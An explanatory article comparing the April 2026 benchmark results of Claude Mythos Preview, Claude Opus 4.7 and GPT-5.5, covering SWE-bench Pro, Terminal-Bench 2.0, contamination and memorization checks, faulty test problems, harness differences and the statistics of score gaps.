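# Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark results compared with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

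## What are the three models, and what did each score?

Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code in response to instructions. Anthropic made the two Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI made GPT-5.5. All three came out within sixteen days in April 2026, and the companies published each model's scores on a range of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets people compare models. The tasks might be exam questions, bugs to fix in real programs, or jobs to carry out on a computer desktop. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

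Anthropic publishes most of its scores in system cards, the documents in which a company reports a model's capability and safety tests. The company that built the model runs most of these tests itself, so it chooses the software, settings and benchmarks. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's launch table includes all three models, so comparing them requires numbers from several documents. The tests also differed in ways that matter when comparing some of the scores.

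### Dates, access and prices

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that, in testing, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them, all without human help. Defenders can use that ability to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to break in, so Anthropic decided to give defenders access first. The company states that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the commitments under which it assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The cybersecurity results below bear on a later dispute over whether Mythos Preview was far enough ahead in that field to warrant the restriction.

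Access ran through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in critical software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and set a price after that of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens are what the customer sends, and output tokens are what the model writes, including its reasoning before the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of the broader Cyber Verification Program,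 which offers qualifying security professionals the company's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks.

Claude Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, and anyone could buy it. Anthropic sold it through its own products and programming interface (API), and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as its predecessor Opus 4.6 and a fifth of the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities in particular, and it released the model with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests. It wanted to learn how these safeguards worked in practice before broadly releasing a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

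OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April to paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding tool, and opened API access a day later. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the API price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version designed for harder questions and more accurate answers, costs $30 and $180 for the same amounts. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity capability "High" on its own risk scale, below "Critical". It gave the public broad access, added classifiers (programs that screen for risky requests), and loosened the limits for verified defenders, a different approach from Anthropic's.

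List prices give only a rough idea of what a job costs. A job that used 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $5.00 with Mythos Preview, $1.00 with Opus 4.7, $1.10 with GPT-5.5 and $6.60 with GPT-5.5 Pro. But the models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Anthropic estimates that the same input can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6, because the two models divide text differently. A model that reasons at greater length also produces more output tokens, which the customer pays for.

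### The scores side by side

Most of the comparison uses five benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, the model resolves issues in real, actively maintained software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, it carries out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, and companies run it both with the model on its own and with tools such as web search and code execution. CyberGym tests vulnerability reproduction, which means triggering a known software flaw from a description of it. In OSWorld-Verified, the model operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard to edit documents, browse the web and manage files.

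| Benchmark (score in %) | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 64.3 | 58.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 82.7 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 46.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 57.2 |
| CyberGym | 83.1 | 73.1 | 81.8 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | 79.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | – |

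In April 2026, before later models changed the standings, Mythos Preview had the highest score in every row except Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.5 led by 0.7 points. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 by 13.5 points on SWE-bench Pro but by only 1.6 on OSWorld-Verified. Of the two models on general sale, Opus 4.7 scored higher on SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-5.5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 13.3 points, on CyberGym by 8.7, and on OSWorld-Verified by less than one.

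The Mythos Preview column comes from that model's system card, except for the CyberGym score, which Anthropic first gave as 0.83. The more exact 83.1 is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were not out when Anthropic wrote the Mythos Preview card, so it compared the model with its own Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It took the competitors' figures from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards. Some of Mythos Preview's leads in that card were therefore larger than the ones above. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for instance, the nearest rival was GPT-5.4 with 75.1%.

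Both GPT-5.5 columns come from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI included Opus 4.7 in its tables but left out Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had published the Mythos Preview scores sixteen days earlier. The three-way comparison therefore combines scores from separate documents rather than from a single test of all three models under the same conditions.

Five of the six Opus 4.7 scores in OpenAI's table match figures published elsewhere. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic repeats 64.3 for SWE-bench Pro, 46.9 and 54.7 for Humanity's Last Exam, and 73.1 for CyberGym. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the same SWE-bench Pro score, along with 77.8 for Mythos Preview. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* also lists 69.4 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores agree to the decimal, which suggests that OpenAI copied Anthropic's results and did not test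 Opus 4.7 itself.

The exception is OSWorld-Verified, where Opus 4.7 scores 78.0 in OpenAI's table and 82.8 in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic says it had fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen, and had raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. The table above uses 78.0 because Mythos Preview's 79.6 also dates from April, before Anthropic reported the fix. Using 82.8 would make Opus 4.7 look better at computer use than Mythos Preview because of the repaired tool.

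That row also has a labeling problem. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls the test "OSWorld", the name of the original benchmark, while OSWorld-Verified is a later revision. Two things indicate that Anthropic meant the revision. It also used the short name in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected every instance to "OSWorld-Verified" within days. And the 75.0% that the Mythos Preview card lists for GPT-5.4 under "OSWorld" is the score OpenAI reports for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified.

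### What lies behind a score

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, testers put it in a harness, software that gives the model tools, passes it the task and runs its actions. In the OSWorld-Verified correction, the repaired tool and the larger allowance together raised Opus 4.7's score by 4.8 points, three times the gap between the best and worst scores in that row. A difference of one or two points between companies with different harnesses could easily come from the harness.

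Testers also choose the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's levels include high, xhigh and max, in rising order. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at max for most of the results in its card, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Each company defines its own levels, so readers cannot tell from the labels whether the models had equal time to think. OpenAI also says it tested in a research environment, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

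Anthropic reports its CyberGym result as pass@1, the share of tasks solved without retries. It gave Mythos Preview one try at each of the 1,507 tasks. On most other benchmarks, it ran the whole set five times and averaged the results. Averaging follows the same principle, because a task solved in two of the five runs adds two fifths of a point, rather than the full point it would add if only the best attempt counted.

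### How large a gap has to be

Even with identical harnesses and settings, two equally good models would rarely get the same score. A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of the same kind would have suited one model a little better and the other a little worse. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation in a score. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the formula is

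standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so *p* is 0.568 and *n* is 2,500. Multiplying 0.568 by 0.432 gives 0.2454. Dividing that by 2,500 gives 0.000098, and the square root is 0.0099, or about 1 percentage point. Chance moves a score by less than two standard errors about 95% of the time, so a fair range for this result is roughly 55% to 59%. Because the error depends on the square root of *n*, a benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve it. The benchmarks in the table differ widely in size, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks.

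Neither company included standard errors in its main tables in April. Anthropic has since begun reporting them for some tests. In its announcement of the later Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model on one science benchmark, and treats a one-point difference between its own result and the public leaderboard's as noise.

Averaging five runs removes only part of the error. A model does not perform identically each time, and its score moves from run to run. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that come with images, single runs of Mythos Preview ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, around an average of 59.0%. More runs smooth out that variation, but they do nothing about the selection of tasks: if 89 tasks happen to suit a model, they will suit it in all five runs. Suppose that the model has its own probability *pᵢ* of solving each task *i*, and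 that testers run the benchmark *k* times. The square of the standard error is then

variance of the *pᵢ* / *n* + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*n* × *k*)

Only the second term shrinks as *k* grows. With a single run, the two terms add up to the simple formula, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The simple formula therefore slightly overstates the variance of a five-run average, unless the model gets the same result on each task every time, in which case extra runs don't reduce the variance.

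The simple formula is also too cautious about the gap between two models that took the same test. Had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 answered two unrelated sets of 2,500 questions, their standard errors would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.4 points for Humanity's Last Exam without tools. But they answered the same questions, and a question that both got right, or both got wrong, is no evidence about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If *b* is the share of questions that only one model solved and *c* the share that only the other solved, the gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

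√( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

In the extreme case where Mythos Preview correctly answered every question that Opus 4.7 did, plus a further 9.9% of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be only 0.6 points. The real value presumably lies between 0.6 and 1.4 points, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The companies' tables list only totals, so readers cannot work out *b* and *c*.

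Contamination is a source of error that would remain however many tasks a benchmark had. It is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can, but does not always, lead to memorization, where the model reproduces an answer seen in training instead of working it out. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's training data included most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. It then altered a hundred of the items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest series in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, which would be unlikely if it were reciting memorized answers. Anthropic also found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images,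 in its training data. It could not readily build a comparable altered set for that benchmark and left the score out of the card.

The table above omits GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, because it was saturated by April 2026. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Mythos Preview scored 94.5%, Opus 4.7 94.2% and GPT-5.5 93.6%. The standard error at that level is about 1.6 points, so the 0.9-point spread is too small to rank the three models.

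## How much better was Mythos Preview at fixing real software issues?

Mythos Preview's largest lead over both other models was on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved 77.8% of the problems, compared with 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to tell how much of the lead reflects skill at fixing software. The solutions are on the public internet, so a model may have seen them in training, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the problems are faulty.

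### How SWE-bench Pro works

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its problems come from the histories of real programs, which are stored as a series of commits, or snapshots of the code after each change. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second resolves an issue in the first, such as a bug or a missing feature. To grade solutions, they used the tests that the second commit added or altered. The other changes became the reference patch, the changes to the program's files that its own programmers made to resolve the issue.

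The model starts from the older commit, with the whole codebase installed and ready to run, and receives a description with up to three parts. The problem statement describes what is wrong or missing, in the style of a bug report. The requirements specify how the finished program must behave, but not how to write it. If the tests will call new functions that the model has to write, an interface section gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. People wrote or edited these descriptions because the original commit messages often had too little detail to work from.

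The model reads the code, edits files and submits a patch. The testers then run two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if both groups pass.

One of the problems comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Its BookWorm component looks up details of new books through Amazon and the ISBNdb database, which often have poor data for books with only a 13-digit ISBN. The task in the problem statement is to add Google Books as a fallback. Under the requirements, the program should use Google Books only when Amazon returns nothing for a 13-digit ISBN and two settings are on. If Google Books returns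 more than one match, the program must log a warning and save nothing. The interface section specifies a function, `fetch_google_book`, and the file it belongs in. The function takes an ISBN and returns Google's raw response, or nothing if the request fails.

The tests would reject a correct solution to this problem if its function had a different name, so the requirements and interface sections are important. When Deng and colleagues removed those sections and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions.

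SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 problems in three sets. The public set has 731 problems from 11 open-source projects. The held-out set has 858 from 12 other open-source projects, and Scale AI keeps it private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public problems. The commercial set has 276 from 18 private codebases obtained from startups. Scale AI publishes scores for this set but not the code.

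All of the April 2026 scores come from the public set, the only one whose problems and solutions anyone could read. Models did much worse on the commercial set in 2025. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the commercial problems. On the public set, it solved 25.9% with a spending limit of $2 per problem, and 41.8% in the paper's main results, which list no such limit. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, an article for developers, interprets the drop as a sign that models are worse at problems that are new to them. That may be right, but startup code could also be harder for other reasons, such as thinner documentation.

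Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro because an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was becoming less useful as a test. Verified has 500 problems from a dozen open-source Python projects. OpenAI had engineers select them in 2024 from the original SWE-bench, published in 2023. Deng and colleagues note that 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines. The reference patches in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, and each changes at least ten lines.

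The other worry about Verified was contamination. For the two open-source sets, Scale AI chose only projects with copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues expect this legal requirement to deter companies from training commercial models on the code, but the code is still on the web. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, checks whether the public problems and their reference patches are visible in public code collections. *AgentSeal* stresses that visibility makes contamination possible but does not prove that a model memorized anything.

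### From percentages to problems

A score of 77.8% means Mythos Preview solved about 569 of the 731 public problems in an average run. Opus 4.7 solved about 470 and GPT-5.5 about 428, so Mythos Preview led by about 99 problems over Opus 4.7 and 140 over GPT-5.5.

The standard error is 1.5 points for Mythos Preview's score and 1.8 for each of the others. Mythos Preview's lead would be nearly six standard errors over Opus 4.7 and about eight over GPT-5.5 even if the models had taken separate sets of problems. Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain, at a little over two standard errors. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.9 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.4, a difference of about seven problems that could easily be chance.

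Test conditions are a bigger concern than chance, particularly for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI ran with its own setup. GPT-5's two scores on the public set, 25.9% and 41.8%, suggest how much a spending limit alone can matter. It is somewhat reassuring that *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports reproducing OpenAI's results for the previous model, GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. GPT-5.5 might still have done better in Anthropic's harness, but the harness would have had to add 19 points to close the gap. This is less of a concern for the comparison with Opus 4.7, since Anthropic tested both Claude models.

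### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Vellum, Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore leads Opus 4.7 by 6.3 points, or about 31 of the 500 problems. GPT-5.5 has no score because OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark two months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which are also relevant to SWE-bench Pro.

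One reason was that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail the description never mentions. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't contain that name, so a model can fix the issue correctly and still fail. Other tests check for work that the description doesn't ask for. In one problem, the tests check fixes for three separate issues, but the description covers only one.

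The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated details that the tests check for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

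This makes Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% hard to interpret. It failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, yet OpenAI had found about 82 that it called "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 of those, and Opus 4.7, with about 62 failures, must have solved at least 20. Perhaps the models remembered the fixes or guessed the missing details from the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, and a better model could score only slightly higher on this test. A co-creator of SWE-bench called Verified saturated at 93.9% in the discussion under *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a post by kmdupree on the forum Hacker News.

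### Anthropic's check for memorization

Anthropic checked for this problem in Mythos Preview's results on SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has problems in nine programming languages. It had tried to remove test material from the training data but still found signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. On one problem, Mythos Preview's patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference patch. The model had first developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference patch at the end.

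To find such cases, Anthropic used a Claude model as an auditor. It compared every patch with the reference patch and gave a probability that the model being tested had memorized the reference patch. Code that matched word for word counted as evidence if there were other ways to write it. Anthropic told the auditor to discount similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. In the Open Library example, a function called `fetch_google_book` would not be evidence of memorization, since the description includes the name.

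A second check used a fixed rule to flag patches that copied a substantial amount of comment text. Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for each other. They don't affect how a program runs, so two people solving the same problem have no reason to word them identically.

Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model in the comparison and dropped a problem for all models if any attempt was flagged. The filter therefore also removed problems that only the older models might have memorized. Anthropic considers this conservative, meaning unfavorable to Mythos Preview.

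Any cutoff for the auditor's probability would be arbitrary, so Anthropic recalculated the scores at every threshold from 0 to 1. A threshold of 1 keeps every problem, and lower thresholds remove more. Anthropic's reference threshold was 0.7, which it says it deliberately set to catch many cases. This removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, which for SWE-bench Pro would be between 58 and 110 problems, and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Pro, at least 20.9 points of the full 24.4-point lead remained. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, though the results became erratic at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 problems were left.

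Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement. It also says that Mythos Preview made consistent gains on internal coding benchmarks that appear in no training data, a claim outsiders cannot check.

The published check compares Mythos Preview only with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model, but its lead over Opus 4.7 can be roughly estimated. Anthropic states in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 announcement that its screens flagged some SWE-bench problems for that model too, and that the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds" without them. On SWE-bench Pro, that margin was 10.9 points. Subtracting it from the 20.9-point lead that Mythos Preview kept over Opus 4.6 gives a lead of about 10 points over Opus 4.7, instead of 13.5. This estimate assumes that "holds" means the margin barely changed and that both screens removed similar problems. Anthropic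 gives no filtered score that could be used to check either assumption.

The filter results also fit some memorization. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and put flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The older models evidently did worse on the flagged problems than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. If Opus 4.6's score fell by the full 3.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, and the filter removed 15% of that benchmark's problems, then Opus 4.6 solved only about a third of the flagged problems, compared with close to 78% for Mythos Preview.

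Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern would appear if Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder problems. It would also appear if the flagged problems were hard and Mythos Preview was better at hard problems. A strong model may be flagged more often because it solves more problems, and a correct patch is more likely than a wrong one to resemble the reference.

If Mythos Preview lost credit for every flagged problem, its SWE-bench Pro score would fall to about 66%, again assuming that the filter removed 15% of problems. It would still be ahead of Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3%, and GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%. Its lead over Opus 4.7 would shrink to about two points, but this comparison penalizes only Mythos Preview.

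That calculation depends on the filter having caught most of the memorized problems, which is the weakest part of the check. The auditor compares finished patches, so it would find little if a model had memorized the idea behind a fix but written it in different code. The auditor is also a Claude model and may have been trained on much of the same code, so it could mistake a memorized solution for the natural way to write one and discount the overlap. Trying every threshold does not help with a problem that the auditor wrongly scored near zero. The rule about comments does not depend on a model's judgment, but it catches only copied comments. A run on Scale AI's 858 held-out problems would be a more direct test, because their selection and task descriptions are private, although the underlying code is still open source.

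### OpenAI's asterisk

OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro row of the coding table in its GPT-5.5 launch announcement. In the Albanian edition, *Prezantojmë GPT‑5.5* (2026), the footnote reads, in translation, "Labs have noted evidence of memorization on this evaluation." The Chinese edition has essentially the same sentence. OpenAI left the benchmark out of the summary table at the top of the announcement. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, relays a remark by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had somewhat played down the result in favor of Expert-SWE, an internal test that other companies cannot run.

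In the table, the asterisk stands beside the benchmark's name, so it applies to GPT-5.5's 58.6% as much as to Opus 4.7's 64.3%. Some readers took it as a comment on Anthropic alone. Natural20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been*, a newsletter issue on the launch, described it as a mark against Anthropic's result. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a short blog post by ddxgz, criticizes Anthropic for not revealing which problems its screens had flagged or what Opus 4.7 would score without them, and OpenAI for not disclosing whether GPT-5.5 shows the same signs of memorization. The post also says that Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 "is NOT real", but the evidence does not establish that. Nobody has published a filtered score for either model, so the lead could be smaller or larger than 5.7 points.

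When OpenAI dropped Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and reported that it had checked that benchmark for contamination too. The cases it found were much rarer and milder than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch. OpenAI did this check before any of the three April models came out. Its findings make wholesale memorization of SWE-bench Pro less likely, but a model can benefit without remembering the complete patch, since a remembered function name can be enough to pass a badly written test.

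### Faulty problems in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public problems. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each problem in its original codebase and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each problem, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

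Most of the faults make correct solutions fail. Some tests enforce details that the description leaves out, some descriptions omit whole requirements, and others mislead the model. In one problem, the model has to write a function that turns entries in a table of contents into formatted text. The examples in the description begin with one space, but the hidden tests expect two. A model that follows the instructions exactly will fail, so passing this problem is more suspicious than failing it.

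A smaller group of problems has the opposite fault, with tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. In the remaining 170 to 180 faulty problems, the main fault can cause correct solutions to fail. If none of these could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%.

Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, slightly above that. It failed only about 162 problems, so it must have solved at least 8 to 18 of the ones whose tests or descriptions can cause correct solutions to fail. The true number is almost certainly higher, because some of its failures were probably on sound problems. Some "broken" problems are evidently still solvable. An overly strict test accepts a solution that happens to match it, and a model can sometimes infer the expected details from nearby code or may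 have memorized them, as GPT-5.2 had with Django.

Mythos Preview's lead seems more likely to come from both sound and broken problems than from broken ones alone, though OpenAI's audit doesn't report separate scores for the sound problems. There are enough problems in question, at 170 to 180, to account for its whole 99-problem lead over Opus 4.7. But Mythos Preview would then have to be no better than Opus 4.7 on the other 550 or so problems, while solving more than half of those whose tests or descriptions work against correct solutions. That would take memorization on a scale that neither company's checks found. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is even larger, at 140 problems.

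The faults matter more for scores above Mythos Preview's than for the comparison in April. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed about 261 and 303 problems. Even if those included every problem with faults that count against correct solutions, the two models also failed at least 80 and 120 others, so they had plenty of room to improve on sound problems. A model that scores 77.8% has much less room. The best score had risen to 80.3% by the time of the audit, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% in June, so further gains depend increasingly on passing bad tests.

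The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis has also dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings and now uses DeepSWE instead, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, criticizes tasks taken from public code because models have already seen the solutions and most of the tasks are small. Datacurve has an interest in criticizing a rival test, but Anthropic and OpenAI also found the problem with public solutions. DeepSWE uses newly written problems with longer solutions, and GPT-5.5 came first on it.

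## Why did GPT-5.5 match Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench?

GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Mythos Preview scored 82.0%, although Mythos Preview scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.7 scored 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The close scores at the top may be partly due to the time limit on each task, which favors fast models, and to the different harnesses the two companies used. When Anthropic ran a partly repaired version of the test with four hours per task, Mythos Preview scored 92.1%. Nobody has published a score for GPT-5.5 under those conditions.

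### How Terminal-Bench works

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute released Terminal-Bench 2.0 in November 2025. Its 89 tasks range from training small AI models to managing servers. A model taking the test works only in the terminal, a text window where programmers type commands to control a computer.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam. The model gets a written instruction and a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files and programs. Each task also has a known correct solution, a set of tests, and limits on time, memory and processors. The tests check what is in the container after the model stops, even if it ran out of time. About 12% of the attempts that ran out of time in the study still passed.

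In one task, which the testing company Vals AI gives as an example, a model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews with a program called fastText. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and at least 62% accurate. The model has to inspect the data, choose settings, run the training and check the result, and each training run uses up some of the time allowed. Only 5% of attempts at this task succeeded across all the models and harnesses that Buchanan and colleagues tried.

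### Less than one task apart

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.12 points. GPT-5.5 solved the equivalent of 73.6 tasks and Mythos Preview 73.0, a gap of about 0.7 points. The standard error of Mythos Preview's score is about 4 points by the simple binomial formula, so this gap is no evidence that either model is better.

Opus 4.7 solved about 62 tasks, 11 or 12 fewer than the others. That gap is about two standard errors even by the simple formula, so it is probably real, at least under the companies' test conditions.

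Margins of error on public leaderboards look smaller. On the 2.0 leaderboard, Snorkel AI, a company that builds training data and benchmarks, lists GPT-5.5 at 82.2% with a 95% margin of 2.2 points. But even 445 independent attempts, five at each of the 89 tasks, would give a margin of about 3.6 points. The published margin evidently covers only the variation between repeated attempts at these tasks, not the error from selecting them. It is the right margin for checking whether a second tester can reproduce the score, but it is too small for judging which model is better at command-line work in general.

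### Two different harnesses

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview with Terminus-2, a plain harness that Terminal-Bench supplies as a common baseline. The model attempted each task five times, for 445 attempts in total, at maximum reasoning effort and with up to a million tokens per task.

In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI does not name the harness it used, but that harness was almost certainly OpenAI's own Codex. GPT-5.5 with Codex scores 82.2% on the leaderboard, only half a point from OpenAI's figure. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI used a "specialized harness" for GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench score, and says this makes the comparison with its own results inexact.

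GPT-5.4 scored 76.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the Codex harness and 55.1% with the plainer Terminus-2 harness, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. When Buchanan and colleagues repeated the comparison on version 2.1 with up to 32 times the normal time per task, most of the gap disappeared. Codex had mainly helped GPT-5.4 work faster, since the model could solve most of the same tasks with Terminus-2 when it had enough time.

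Terminus-2 also slows down Claude models. It types commands into a terminal session and has to wait for them to finish. Anthropic has since stopped using it, and the system card for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, explains that Terminus-2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent, another simple harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminus-2 and 82.7% with mini-SWE-agent, both at high effort. The two runs also used different cloud services, so the harness may not account for all 8 points. Still, Mythos Preview might well have scored above 82.0% in April with a faster harness.

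Opus 4.7 also scored higher with a different harness. On the 2.0 leaderboard it reached 80.2% with WOZCODE, nearly 11 points above its launch figure and only about 2 below Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because Opus 4.7 was using one of its best harnesses and Mythos Preview a basic one. GPT-5.5 also improved with another harness, scoring 84.7%.

### How a time limit penalizes a slow model

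Terminal-Bench limits the total elapsed time (wall-clock time) for each task, including the time the model spends writing, the time its commands take to run, and any delay in the connection between them.

Suppose a task allows 15 minutes and running the model's commands takes five. In the remaining ten minutes, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 30,000 tokens, and one that writes 100 per second can produce 60,000. The faster model can try an approach that fails and start again in the time the slower one may need for its first attempt. Reasoning also takes time, so a higher effort setting can lower the score if the model is still reasoning when time runs out.

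Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on a production endpoint, the kind customers use, because a slower one would have left time for fewer steps. It still argued that the time limits were quite restrictive for models that reason at length and risked hiding real improvements. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 produces tokens as fast as GPT-5.4 in normal service and used fewer of them on Terminal-Bench, which helps when time is limited.

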